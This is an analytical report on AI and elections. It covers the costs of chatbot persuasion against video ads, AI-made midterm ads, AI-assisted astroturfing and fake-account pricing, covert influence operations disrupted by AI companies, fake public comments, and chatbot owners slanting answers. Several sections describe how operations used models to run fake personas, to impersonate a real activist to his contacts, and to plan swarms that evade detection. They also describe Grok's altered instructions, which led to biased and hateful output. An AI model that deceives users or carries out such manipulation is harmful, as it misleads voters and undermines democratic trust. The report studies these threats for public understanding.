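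The Meta figures are somewhat favorable to the chatbot, because they include conversations in which the person typed only one message. Of the 102 people who came for the dollar, 29 did so. Counting only the other 73 raises the cost per vote from $53 to $73. Even two messages may be too few to match the 5-point effect, since the median participant in the experiment that produced it took four turns.

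Campaign practitioners told the team to expect video adverts to cost about $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents a view. The team assumed that an advert shown to ordinary YouTube viewers would have a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one extra supporter for every 2,000 views, which works out to $100 per vote.

### How many people would talk

On these figures the chatbot is cheaper, but few people want to talk to it. The advert offering a dollar reached 8,253 people, of whom 73, a little under 1%, typed at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing it to 130 million people, about half of all US adults, would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Recruiting through Prolific would reach far fewer people. It has around 110,000 active users in the country, and conversations with all of them would yield about 5,500 votes.

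The 57,000 votes would be spread across the country, although that many in the right place could decide a close election. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 12,000 votes. Showing the advert to every adult in a state roughly Georgia's size, with 8 million adults, would produce about 3,500 votes at the same rates. The true figure might well be lower, because a university ran the adverts and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organisations.

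The national campaign would cost about $4 million at the prices the team paid. A rich donor or a foreign government could easily afford that, so money is not the main obstacle. More money could buy more views or larger rewards, but even when offered a dollar, more than 99% of the people who saw the advert were unwilling to hold a short conversation.

Video avoids this problem because viewers don't have to agree to anything. YouTube's planning estimate was that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people. But if the effect is only 0.05 points, that campaign would win 21,000 votes. Per person shown the advert, that is nearly the same as the effect of the Meta advert for the chatbot (0.044 points). The team's conclusion that video is much easier to scale up therefore holds only if video works better than they assumed when they calculated its cost.

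### An uneven comparison

Participants shown the video had to watch it, and the researchers told them to pay careful attention. To estimate how much of the effect would remain outside the experiment, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners about YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip. The median estimate was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest estimate, 1%, which reduced the video's lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05. They did not reduce the chatbot's 5 points.

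The estimate of $100 per vote also uses the higher of two prices for video, $50 per 1,000 views. Non-skippable adverts cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, according to Google's own figures. At those prices, each vote would cost about $5 to $16, even with the 1% assumption.

The team disclosed all this and had reasons for it. Experts tend to be overconfident when they predict what persuades people, and field experiments often find very small effects. Both choices favour the chatbot, which makes the paper's main conclusion safer. If chatbots are only modestly cheaper even under these assumptions, they probably don't give campaigns a dramatic new power. But these choices also make the $100 an upper bound for video, which is easy to mistake for a best guess. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), a news report on the version published in the *Journal of Experimental Political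 Science*, gives the comparison as $48 to $75 against $100 without mentioning the unequal cut.

Applying the same cut to both methods gives a very different picture:

| Share of the laboratory effect that survives | Video advert at 5 cents a view | Chatbot at $2.39 a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 |
| 14% | $7 | $340 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 |

The published comparison uses the video advert figure from the first row and the chatbot figure from the last. One conversation costs as much as 48 views of the advert, and in the experiment a conversation had about the same effect as a single view. So the chatbot is more cost-effective only if the share of its effect that survives outside the experiment is more than 48 times the advert's. If 1% of the advert's effect survives, more than 48% of the chatbot's would have to. If 14% does, the chatbot would have to work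 almost seven times as well on ordinary voters as it did in the experiment. The newer models in Chen and colleagues' follow-up were about 1.5 times as persuasive as the advert on immigration, which would lower the ratio from 48 to about 32. At the experts' median, the chatbot would still be much less cost-effective than the advert.

Equal cuts are probably too large for the chatbot, though, because a person who types replies is paying attention, while a person with an advert playing may not be watching. On Prolific, almost no cut may be needed, because a campaign would be paying the same people to do the same thing as the researchers did. This makes $48 the most believable of the chatbot figures, but only for 110,000 people. On Meta, some cut is necessary because, judging by the transcripts, people there seemed less persuadable, or less willing to engage, than those on Prolific.

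The video figure also has a weakness, because the 5-point lasting effect came from a teacher's three-minute story, while the price is for ordinary adverts, which are much shorter. In a second experiment, adverts of 30 to 60 seconds were about as persuasive as the chatbot, but the team measured opinions only straight afterwards. Even so, video is probably cheaper for a campaign that has to buy its audience, and only a large error in the experts' median would change that.

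### What campaign contact achieves in the field

Joshua Kalla, one of the team, already had reason to expect small effects from any method. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), he and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In such experiments, a campaign contacts randomly chosen voters, for instance on the doorstep or by post, and researchers later compare them with voters it didn't contact. On average, contact had about zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. It did have some effect when it came long before election day and researchers measured the result immediately, but that effect faded.

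If the effect is zero, no amount of money buys a vote, so $7 can't be the general price of one. At best, the figure applies to questions on which many people have no firm opinion, such as college fees for immigrants. In a general election, most voters know which party they prefer, and one more message rarely changes that.

An average of about zero is also consistent with very small effects. An experiment that simply compared two equal groups would need roughly 16 million voters in each to reliably detect a difference of 0.05 points, so the assumption behind the $100 figure is almost impossible to check. The experts' median implies an effect of 0.7 points, which a large but feasible experiment could detect with about 80,000 voters per group.

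The field experiments are a bigger problem for the persuasion view than the price of adverts. Many of the contacts in them were conversations with canvassers, who could listen and respond much as a chatbot does. To swing a general election, a chatbot would have to persuade voters, which those canvassers mostly failed to do, and the experiments on chatbots have not yet shown that it can.

The capital view is right about the main constraint, since nearly all of the cost is for getting people's attention. A firm whose chatbot people already use would pay only the 5 cents for computing, or about $1 per vote if the full 5-point effect held. Few of those users are asking about elections, however. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The sums are also too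 small for money alone to explain who has influence. Many people can afford a $4 million campaign, and all of them would face the same public reluctance to talk.

### Chatbots that text first

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, some candidates tried to get around that reluctance by having chatbots text voters first. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with this. They gave a language model approved material and told it how to engage voters. It could then hold thousands of conversations a day and record what each person cared about. In some cases it also tried to change their minds.

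One of the users was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, who described himself as "personally pretty against AI". He called the decision to use it probably the most complicated of his campaign. Candidates in his position rarely have enough volunteers to talk to most voters, so a language model gave a candidate with little money the reach that his richer rivals could already buy. Those rivals can also use a language model, and it costs them less than hiring canvassers.

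A campaign that texts people doesn't have to advertise for people to talk to, so each conversation costs the price of a text divided by the share of people who respond, plus computing. Suppose a text costs 3 cents and one person in 50 starts to talk. A conversation then costs $1.55, and a vote costs $31 at the full 5-point effect. To match the advert's $7 per vote, about one person in ten would have to talk. These prices and response rates are invented, but they show that the response rate matters far more than the cost of the model.

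NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some in the political texting industry expect AI to be revolutionary, while others think texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. If every campaign uses texts to start conversations, voters may well learn to ignore them all. The information chatbots collect about voters may be more useful to campaigns than the arguments they make. Campaigns have always paid pollsters and canvassers to find out what people care about, and a chatbot can collect that from anyone who answers, whether or not it persuades them.

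### Adverts made with AI

Campaigns also used AI to make adverts, mostly videos. These adverts come more from image, voice and video generators than from chatbots, but they are a useful test of whether cheaper production gives a campaign more influence. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, counted them through the year. In its first count, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, the group found 33 adverts, 20 of which had appeared since the start of April. The September figures below are from the group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures are from its next update, as reported in Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) and Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026).

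| Count in 2026 | Adverts | Spending | Share of adverts from the Republican side | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| To 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 27% |

The group had found less than $50,000 of spending to promote AI-generated ads in the entire 2024 campaign. After the 2026 midterms, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the total for that election at $187 million. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of the ads.

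All these counts are too low, because the researchers can include only adverts that carry a disclaimer, that journalists or an advertising tracker have identified, or that their own staff have confirmed. The amounts are estimates of what campaigns spent on showing the adverts, and an advert counts in full even if AI supplied only a shot of a handshake that would once have come from stock footage. By October the average was more than $600,000 per advert. AI may have made the videos cheaper to produce, but campaigns still had to pay to show them. The $187 million is less than 3% of all advertising spending in the campaign, which had passed $7 billion by late October according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026).

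AI probably changed campaigns more behind the scenes. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants that Greenwood cites, 83% of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Campaigns have used them to draft scripts and fundraising emails and to analyse data. This saves staff time, which a campaign can use for more advertising, but it doesn't make voters easier to convince.

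In the Texas Senate race, where spending was heavy, the Republican, Ken Paxton, ran an advert showing an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that Talarico had never given. Talarico won. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) calls Talarico one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year and reports Republican strategists saying that campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

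The election results don't establish the headline's verdict. Republicans lost at every level and also ran most of the AI-made adverts, so the effect of the adverts can't be separated from everything else that hurt the party. Paxton might have lost by more without the adverts. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false claims may influence voters even when they recognise an advert as AI-made, and that some voters may stop believing anything. Neither effect would necessarily help the side that paid for the adverts.

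The Texas race also doesn't fit a simple version of the capital view well. Advertisers spent about $185 million on it over the four weeks to 25 October, and only about 30% of that was on the Democratic side, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. By then most Texans had probably seen many adverts already, so further spending may have achieved very little. Spending on exposure probably matters more in contests that voters hear little about.

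## Can AI make a fake popular movement work?

Astroturfing means inventing supporters for a cause, whereas a campaign that buys adverts or texts voters has to win people over in its own name. People judge an idea partly by how many others seem to hold it, so an organiser who can fake that support may not need a good argument. Software that ranks posts by the reactions they get may then show the fake supporters' posts to real readers, and journalists may report the fake support as news.

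### What a fake crowd needs

An astroturfer needs five things, and a language model helps much more with some than with others.

| Input | What the operator has to get | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Posts, comments and articles that don't look copied | Makes them almost free, in many languages |
| Personas | Names, life stories and habits for the supposed supporters | Makes them much cheaper, with image generators supplying the faces |
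| Verified accounts | A working phone number or other proof for each supporter | Almost nothing |
| Distribution | Real people who see the posts | Little, unless an editor, a broadcaster or ranking software passes them on |
| Evasion | Accounts that don't look as if one person runs them | Varies the wording, but doesn't hide shared servers or registration dates |

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation of about 70 invented news sites, which Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The operation used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalism with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of reporters who did not exist. Each site had its own account on X, and more than 250 other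 fake accounts commented.

But the operator had registered the sites within ten weeks and hosted them all in one place. On 11 September 2025, several of them published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, all about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Few real readers reacted to any of it.

Using a company's chatbot also creates a new way to get caught, because the company can see the drafts. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which helped expose campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. An operator who runs an open-weight model on his own computers avoids this risk, so AI companies' reports probably miss some of the most careful operations.

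### The price of an account

To check that a new user is a person, many platforms send a code to the user's phone. Vendors with racks of SIM cards, known as SIM farms, receive these codes and sell them. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduces an index of their prices on more than 500 platforms, along with a study in *Science* based on its first year of data. The averages for the year to July 2025 varied enormously between countries:

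| Country | One verification | 10,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $800 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |

The Cambridge team's attempts to verify fake American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with codes from one large vendor and over 90% of the time with codes from another. Much of the difference came from the type of SIM, since platforms now block many of the cheap virtual numbers. If a buyer paid the average American price for every attempt, including the failures, 10,000 working accounts would cost about $12,400 at the lower success rate and $2,900 at the higher one.

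A verified account still has no followers and no history. In another of Anthropic's cases, an Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform ran about a thousand fake X accounts, which behaved like ordinary users for a while before joining a campaign and regularly changed their internet addresses. This takes time and software, which Claude helped build. A usable account therefore costs more than the figures in the table, but a small company could still afford it.

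Fake reactions are cheap too. A 2022 study co-written by Anton Dek, one of the leaders of the Cambridge project, found that about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post. A fake comment cost about five euro cents before chatbots were in wide use, so an astroturfer who gets the text for free saves at most that much per comment. At the same prices, 1,000 fake views cost about 12 US cents. Campaigns expect to pay $50 for 1,000 real views of a video advert, over 400 times as much.

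Fake views are worth buying only if they lead to real ones, for instance by getting ranking software to treat a post as popular. The Malaysian platform let its users choose how many artificial views a target should get, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views in support of the sitting prime minister. The platform's own records showed millions of views and likes for one senior official. Anthropic could not verify those figures and found no evidence that the operation had spread into real communities.

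### What prices show before elections

The Cambridge team also looked at prices in the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the team found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. This may be because Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so anyone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. On Facebook, most readers wouldn't notice that an account posting about an American election was registered in Russia.

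The pattern fits the team's interpretation that demand from influence operations surged. But prices don't identify the buyers, who may include ordinary scammers. Prices can also rise because supply falls, for example if platforms block more numbers before a vote. They are a poor guide to quantity too, because a large increase in orders might barely move the price if vendors can easily add SIM cards. The index also can't show whether a language model wrote the messages or whether anybody believed them.

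For the same reasons, the flat prices on Facebook don't show that its users were safe from fake accounts. The increases also wouldn't deter many buyers. WhatsApp verifications cost $1.02 on average worldwide, so a 15% rise adds about $1,500 to the price of 10,000 verifications. Price differences between countries matter far more. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. A change in SIM rules could matter more than a better language model to an astroturfer who needs local numbers.

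### The warning about swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will remove limits that held back older influence operations. Its main example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans on Twitter in 2016. Only 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The paper partly attributes these results to the agency's reliance on human workers, who are expensive and slow to learn from their mistakes.

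They expect swarms to replace it. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying what they say, and adjust to people's reactions. It can work across several platforms with little human supervision. Such a swarm might map a social network, find communities that look receptive and join them with suitable personas. Its agents could try many versions of a message, copy the ones that worked and support each other in conversation. They could stay for months, talking mostly about other things.

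A fake movement is dangerous because its accounts appear independent. When a hundred strangers separately reach the same conclusion, their agreement is evidence for it, but a reader can't see when one operator runs all hundred accounts and their agreement adds nothing. Schroeder and colleagues also worry about coordinated harassment that drives critics out of public life and a general loss of trust once people realise how many accounts could be fake. They add that swarms could fill the web with text for future chatbots to learn from.

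They say these harms are more likely on platforms that reward engagement, and less likely if people retreat to smaller groups or trust professional journalism more. Faster learning might not have won the Russian operation of 2016 a larger audience. The size of its audience may have depended more on who wanted to read such accounts than on how quickly the staff could revise their posts.

A year later, in October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They proposed a ladder of four levels, and the cases Anthropic had published a month earlier fit mostly on its lower rungs:

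| Level | What happens | Nearest case from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | People use a model to write, translate or vary messages | A Kenyan operator ordered political tweets in batches of exactly 50 |
| Coordinated personas | Accounts keep separate identities, but people direct them | The LKM network and its invented reporters |
| Adaptive campaign | Agents change messages or targets in response to reactions, with less supervision | Partly, a network linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group |
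| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change intermediate goals and redistribute the work among themselves | None |

The MEK-linked network shared an AI agent that kept long-term memory files and could produce content without someone directing each session. Operators had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and hold live conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. But a committee of people still approved content, so the network was well short of an autonomous swarm.

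Swarms that worked as intended would be hard to find, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a cruder technique. Still, the most recent cases support the prediction by Schroeder and colleagues that mixed operations will come first. In these operations, people provide the accounts, credibility and knowledge of the local language and politics, and use models to produce content in volume.

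### Is attention the real shortage?

The blogger Scott Alexander had made the opposite case in 2023. He pointed out that persuasive articles against vaccines already existed and few people read them. He argued that what people see depends on media coverage and their own habits, so a million machine-written articles would change little. He also expected people to ignore strangers online, as they already ignore spam, and platforms to tighten their checks if people didn't. If propaganda bots did work, he thought governments and other well-resourced institutions would gain most, because they would have better bots and platforms would tolerate those bots.

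Most of the evidence on reach supports him about attention. Anthropic rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Higher categories mean wider exposure, and the top ones require something like broad public attention or an effect on policy. Eight of the nine influence operations in its report have a rating:

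| Operation | What it produced or ran | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Tweets in batches of 50 | One |
| LKM Company | 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| MEK-linked network | Impersonation, avatars and coordinated Instagram accounts | Two |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
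| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, personas and content in several languages | Three |
| Network directed by officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | About 300 fake accounts and a front organisation | Three |
| Russian-run content in the Central African Republic | Daily radio material | Four |

In these cases, how much text an operation produced had little to do with how many people it reached. The operation with the highest rating used Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner. The station had listeners long before anybody there could use Claude. The unrated case involved staff and contractors of Russian state media, whose text ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that was read on air. In sub-Saharan Africa, a radio transmitter may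 be more useful for spreading a message than any number of X accounts. Schroeder and colleagues cite estimates that 36% of people in the region covered by the International Telecommunication Union's Africa office used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries.

Even a Category Three rating can overstate an operation's impact. In October 2024 OpenAI gave that rating to a Russian operation that ran a site called Newstop Africa, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with other media, which were probably fictional. By August 2025 the site's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts seemed to have more than four retweets. The site's TikTok videos, all with an AI newsreader, drew between 87 and 63,300 views, so the same production method gave very uneven results.

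Several more campaigns in OpenAI's 2026 cases had little success. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout by China-linked accounts that tried to exploit American worries about data centres. It put a related campaign, which spread a false story that ChatGPT had leaked user data, in Category One. OpenAI also described an unusually elaborate Russia-linked campaign that seems to have reached fairly small audiences. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that this campaign was rated at the lower end of Category Three, but notes that an established brand with accounts and supposed experts can wait for a crisis to exploit.

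These companies see only their own customers, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones. It also can't see what happens to content after it leaves Claude, and it stopped some operations before they could find an audience. So the table isn't a fair sample of what astroturfers can achieve, although if successes were common, more of them would probably appear among the notable cases.

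### Operations that borrowed an audience

Two operations did much better, and neither relied mainly on a crowd of fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes one from Iran and one from Russia. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI put the Iranian operation in Category Four and the Russian one in Category Five, and that they were the first it had reported that it considers high-impact. Few of its earlier cases had been placed above Category Two.

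The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered real publications articles about the war between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. ChatGPT polished the articles and wrote the pitches to editors. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but we can't tell from that how many people read the articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

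That was six or seven articles a month, compared with LKM's thousands, and it earned a rating two categories higher. ChatGPT was useful here for the quality of its writing rather than the volume. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, as saying that the copy seemed authentic enough for "legitimate outlets" to publish it. Before chatbots, poor English might have stopped an operator at the first email to an editor.

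The Russian operation ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank on Latin America with an invented leader called Mia Clark. It hired real researchers in the region, who wrote much of what it published and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operation used ChatGPT to help with fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. In one recording, a supposed Ukrainian consul insulted Ecuadorians. In another, which circulated during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it.

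OpenAI said the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The Russian group had money for wages, and OpenAI found signs of a link to Politology, a successor to Wagner's influence operations. Anthropic linked the radio operation in the Central African Republic to the same organisation.

These cases weaken Alexander's argument about strangers. Editors screen strangers as part of their job, yet about a dozen publications let the Iranian personas through. The MEK-linked network instead impersonated a man whose contacts already trusted him, and sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 people at once. Ignoring strangers offers little protection if a program can pass for a colleague or a friend, although impersonating each trusted person takes more work than creating a new account. Platforms' checks have also been weaker than Alexander hoped, judging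 by the price of a verification.

His claim about resources has held up better, at least for reach. State bodies or their contractors ran most of the operations that spread furthest, and several commercial ones worked for whoever paid. The Bangladeshi case is a partial exception. One person in a provincial district rotated through 29 Claude accounts to make fake news supporting a party out of power, and boasted that "no one knows the news is fake". Matching videos appeared on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, but Anthropic found no sign that they had spread further. Language models let people with few resources run operations that look much larger than they are, but most of those who have reached a wider audience so far already had a broadcaster, a staff or a way to get published in somebody else's newspaper.

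Alexander also expected the fear of exposure to discourage companies and governments from using bots that posed as friends. This argument seems less convincing now that a government can hire an agency and deny involvement. Anthropic found two cases in which advertising or marketing firms ran political operations alongside ordinary commercial work.

### From publication to changed opinions

Even for the successful operations, the evidence shows only that material reached real media or provoked a response. Neither the accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI nor the Breakout Scale measures a change in opinion, and a million people can hear a rumour without believing it. A fact-check or an official denial shows that somebody thought a story was spreading enough to need one, but it may also introduce the story to people who had missed it.

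A rumour can still do harm without changing anybody's politics. People in La Paz who half-believed the recording might have stored water or joined a protest that week. A survey of political opinion or a count of views wouldn't capture those effects. To measure them, researchers would need something like a comparison between neighbourhoods that heard the recording at different times. Of the cases here, researchers looked for an effect on opinions only in the 2016 Russian operation, and they found none.

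*After the Vote*, a review by the social media monitoring group Open Measures, describes thousands of accounts spreading reports of power cuts and faulty machines on election day in the 2026 American midterms. The accounts suggested that someone had planned these problems to stop Republicans from voting. Many of the accounts and communities involved had spread similar stories about earlier elections. When the results came in, many began claiming that the numbers were statistically impossible.

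The rumours died down considerably after Donald Trump told the *New York Times* that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later shared posts that questioned the voting machines, but these did not spread much further, and Open Measures saw no disruptive protests. The timing suggests that the movement depended more on what its leader did than on the number of posts. However, rumours often fade once counting ends, and the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress. If the movement did depend on its leader, a fake crowd would have had trouble producing the same effect. Followers were waiting for a person with authority to act, and some were angry when they concluded that he wouldn't.

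### When officials count the crowd

Messages to officials work differently because the sender doesn't have to compete for attention or change anyone's mind about the issue. A regulator's staff have to receive the comments that people send, and a legislator's office may keep a tally of letters for and against a bill. Fake messages only have to look like they came from separate members of the public when someone counts them.

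Astroturfers faked public opinion on a huge scale before language models could help. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general found in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Firms working for a pro-repeal campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal had used software to submit more than 7.7 million under invented names.

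The commission repealed the rule, as its majority had planned before most of the comments arrived, so the fakes probably didn't change the outcome. American agencies have to answer significant arguments in comments but don't have to do what most commenters want. Many of the fakes were easy to group because they repeated the same sentences. A language model removes that clue by wording each comment differently.

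In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether officials would notice machine-written emails. They sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators, some written by people and others by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) reports that legislators were less likely to answer the machine-written emails, but by less than two percentage points. Current models would probably close that gap, although officials now have more reason to be suspicious. The experiment shows that a machine can pass as a constituent, but it measured only replies, so we don't know from it whether many such emails would change how legislators vote.

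In June 2025, Southern California's regional air-quality board rejected rules meant to move households away from gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails against them. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that the campaign had used CiviClick, an advocacy platform that advertises its AI tools. When the agency's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, some said they had not written to the board. Other opponents had also lobbied the board, so nobody can tell from the vote alone how much the emails mattered. A comment written with AI also isn't necessarily fake, since people can use a chatbot to express objections they really hold.

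Anthropic's UAE case involved only two speakers, but two apparently independent witnesses at a hearing may have more influence than 300 accounts on X. The operator used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and had Claude write testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. The speeches didn't mention the UAE, which had an interest in the war in Sudan. Anthropic says in its summary that ghost-written testimony was delivered in a live session, but in its account of the case it says it couldn't confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

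Unlike ordinary readers, officials can often ask for a name and address and check them. They don't have to check every message. Suppose half of a large batch uses real people's names without permission, and the agency gets honest answers from 20 senders picked at random. The chance that all 20 confirm they sent their messages is about one in a million. If only 5% of the batch is forged, that chance rises to 36%, but a forgery that small adds little to the count. This works less well if the people whose names were stolen rarely reply, and invented people won't reply at all, so the agency also has to treat missing replies as a warning sign.

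## Who gains power when people ask chatbots for advice?

Most of the campaigns and influence operations described so far had to reach people who had not asked to hear from them. People who ask a chatbot for advice start the conversation themselves, so whoever shapes the answer already has their attention. They are probably also less wary of a chatbot than of a stranger who messages them about politics, because they see it as more like a reference book than a campaigner.

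The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County who had to choose between candidates in dozens of local contests. Partly for fun, she photographed her ballot and asked Claude for help. In experiments, chatbots changed people's minds most on questions that people had probably thought little about, and a ballot like Taylor's has many such questions.

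### How many people ask

Roughly half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center figures in Drozdiak's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (2026). Estimates of how many ask them about elections vary widely. The Pew survey mentioned earlier put the figure at 8% of adults. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* puts it at 10 to 15%. Schaul and Duncan's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. That question seems to have been the broadest, since it covered AI in general, and some people may have been thinking of the AI summaries above search results.

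Even 8% of American adults is about 21 million people, nearly 20 times the 1.1 million conversations that Chen and colleagues expected from a national advertising campaign.

The formula for average opinion shift gives a rough estimate of how much chatbots could sway an election. Suppose every chatbot leaned the same way and moved the people who asked by 3 points, and a third of that lasted until polling day. Average opinion would move by 0.08 points if 8% of voters asked, and by 0.4 points if 40% did. On an obscure ballot measure, where a chatbot might move people by 10 points, the shift could reach 1.3 points if 40% asked. But several companies share these users, and many people probably only want to know where to vote. One chatbot's owner would therefore struggle to swing a national election unless it was extremely close, but might decide a close local one.

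### What the owner controls

A company can shape its chatbot's answers through post-training. It can also write standing instructions, which are text that the software places before every conversation and users normally don't see. When the chatbot searches the web, the company's software also influences which pages the model reads. Post-training takes skill and computing power, but an employee can rewrite the standing instructions in minutes, and the change can affect every conversation.

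The best-known examples from 2025 involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, users discovered that Grok's standing instructions included one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said somebody had changed the instructions without authorisation, and it started publishing them. In July, Grok received a new instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and within days it was praising Hitler on X. xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update that had been live for 16 hours.

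A less dramatic change that month is better evidence of an owner's power. Grok had told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates, one of his regular concerns. The *New York Times* described the episode that September and put 41 political questions to successive versions of the chatbot. By 11 July, the answers to more than half had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, so xAI's control was imprecise. But unlike praise for Hitler, an answer about birth rates gives users no obvious sign that anyone has interfered.

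Two experiments show that slanted chatbots can sway their users. Fisher and colleagues recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans for *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). Some talked to a chatbot secretly instructed to answer like a left-wing or right-wing partisan, and others to one without such instructions. The participants gave opinions on little-known policies and divided up an imaginary city's budget. People from both parties moved towards the chatbot's slant, even when it contradicted their own politics.

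In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested words favouring one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. These people were using the assistant for help with a task, so the result is more relevant to everyday use than an experiment in which a chatbot openly argues for a candidate. But most people in both studies probably had weak opinions on the subject, so neither study shows that a slanted assistant could change how a committed partisan votes.

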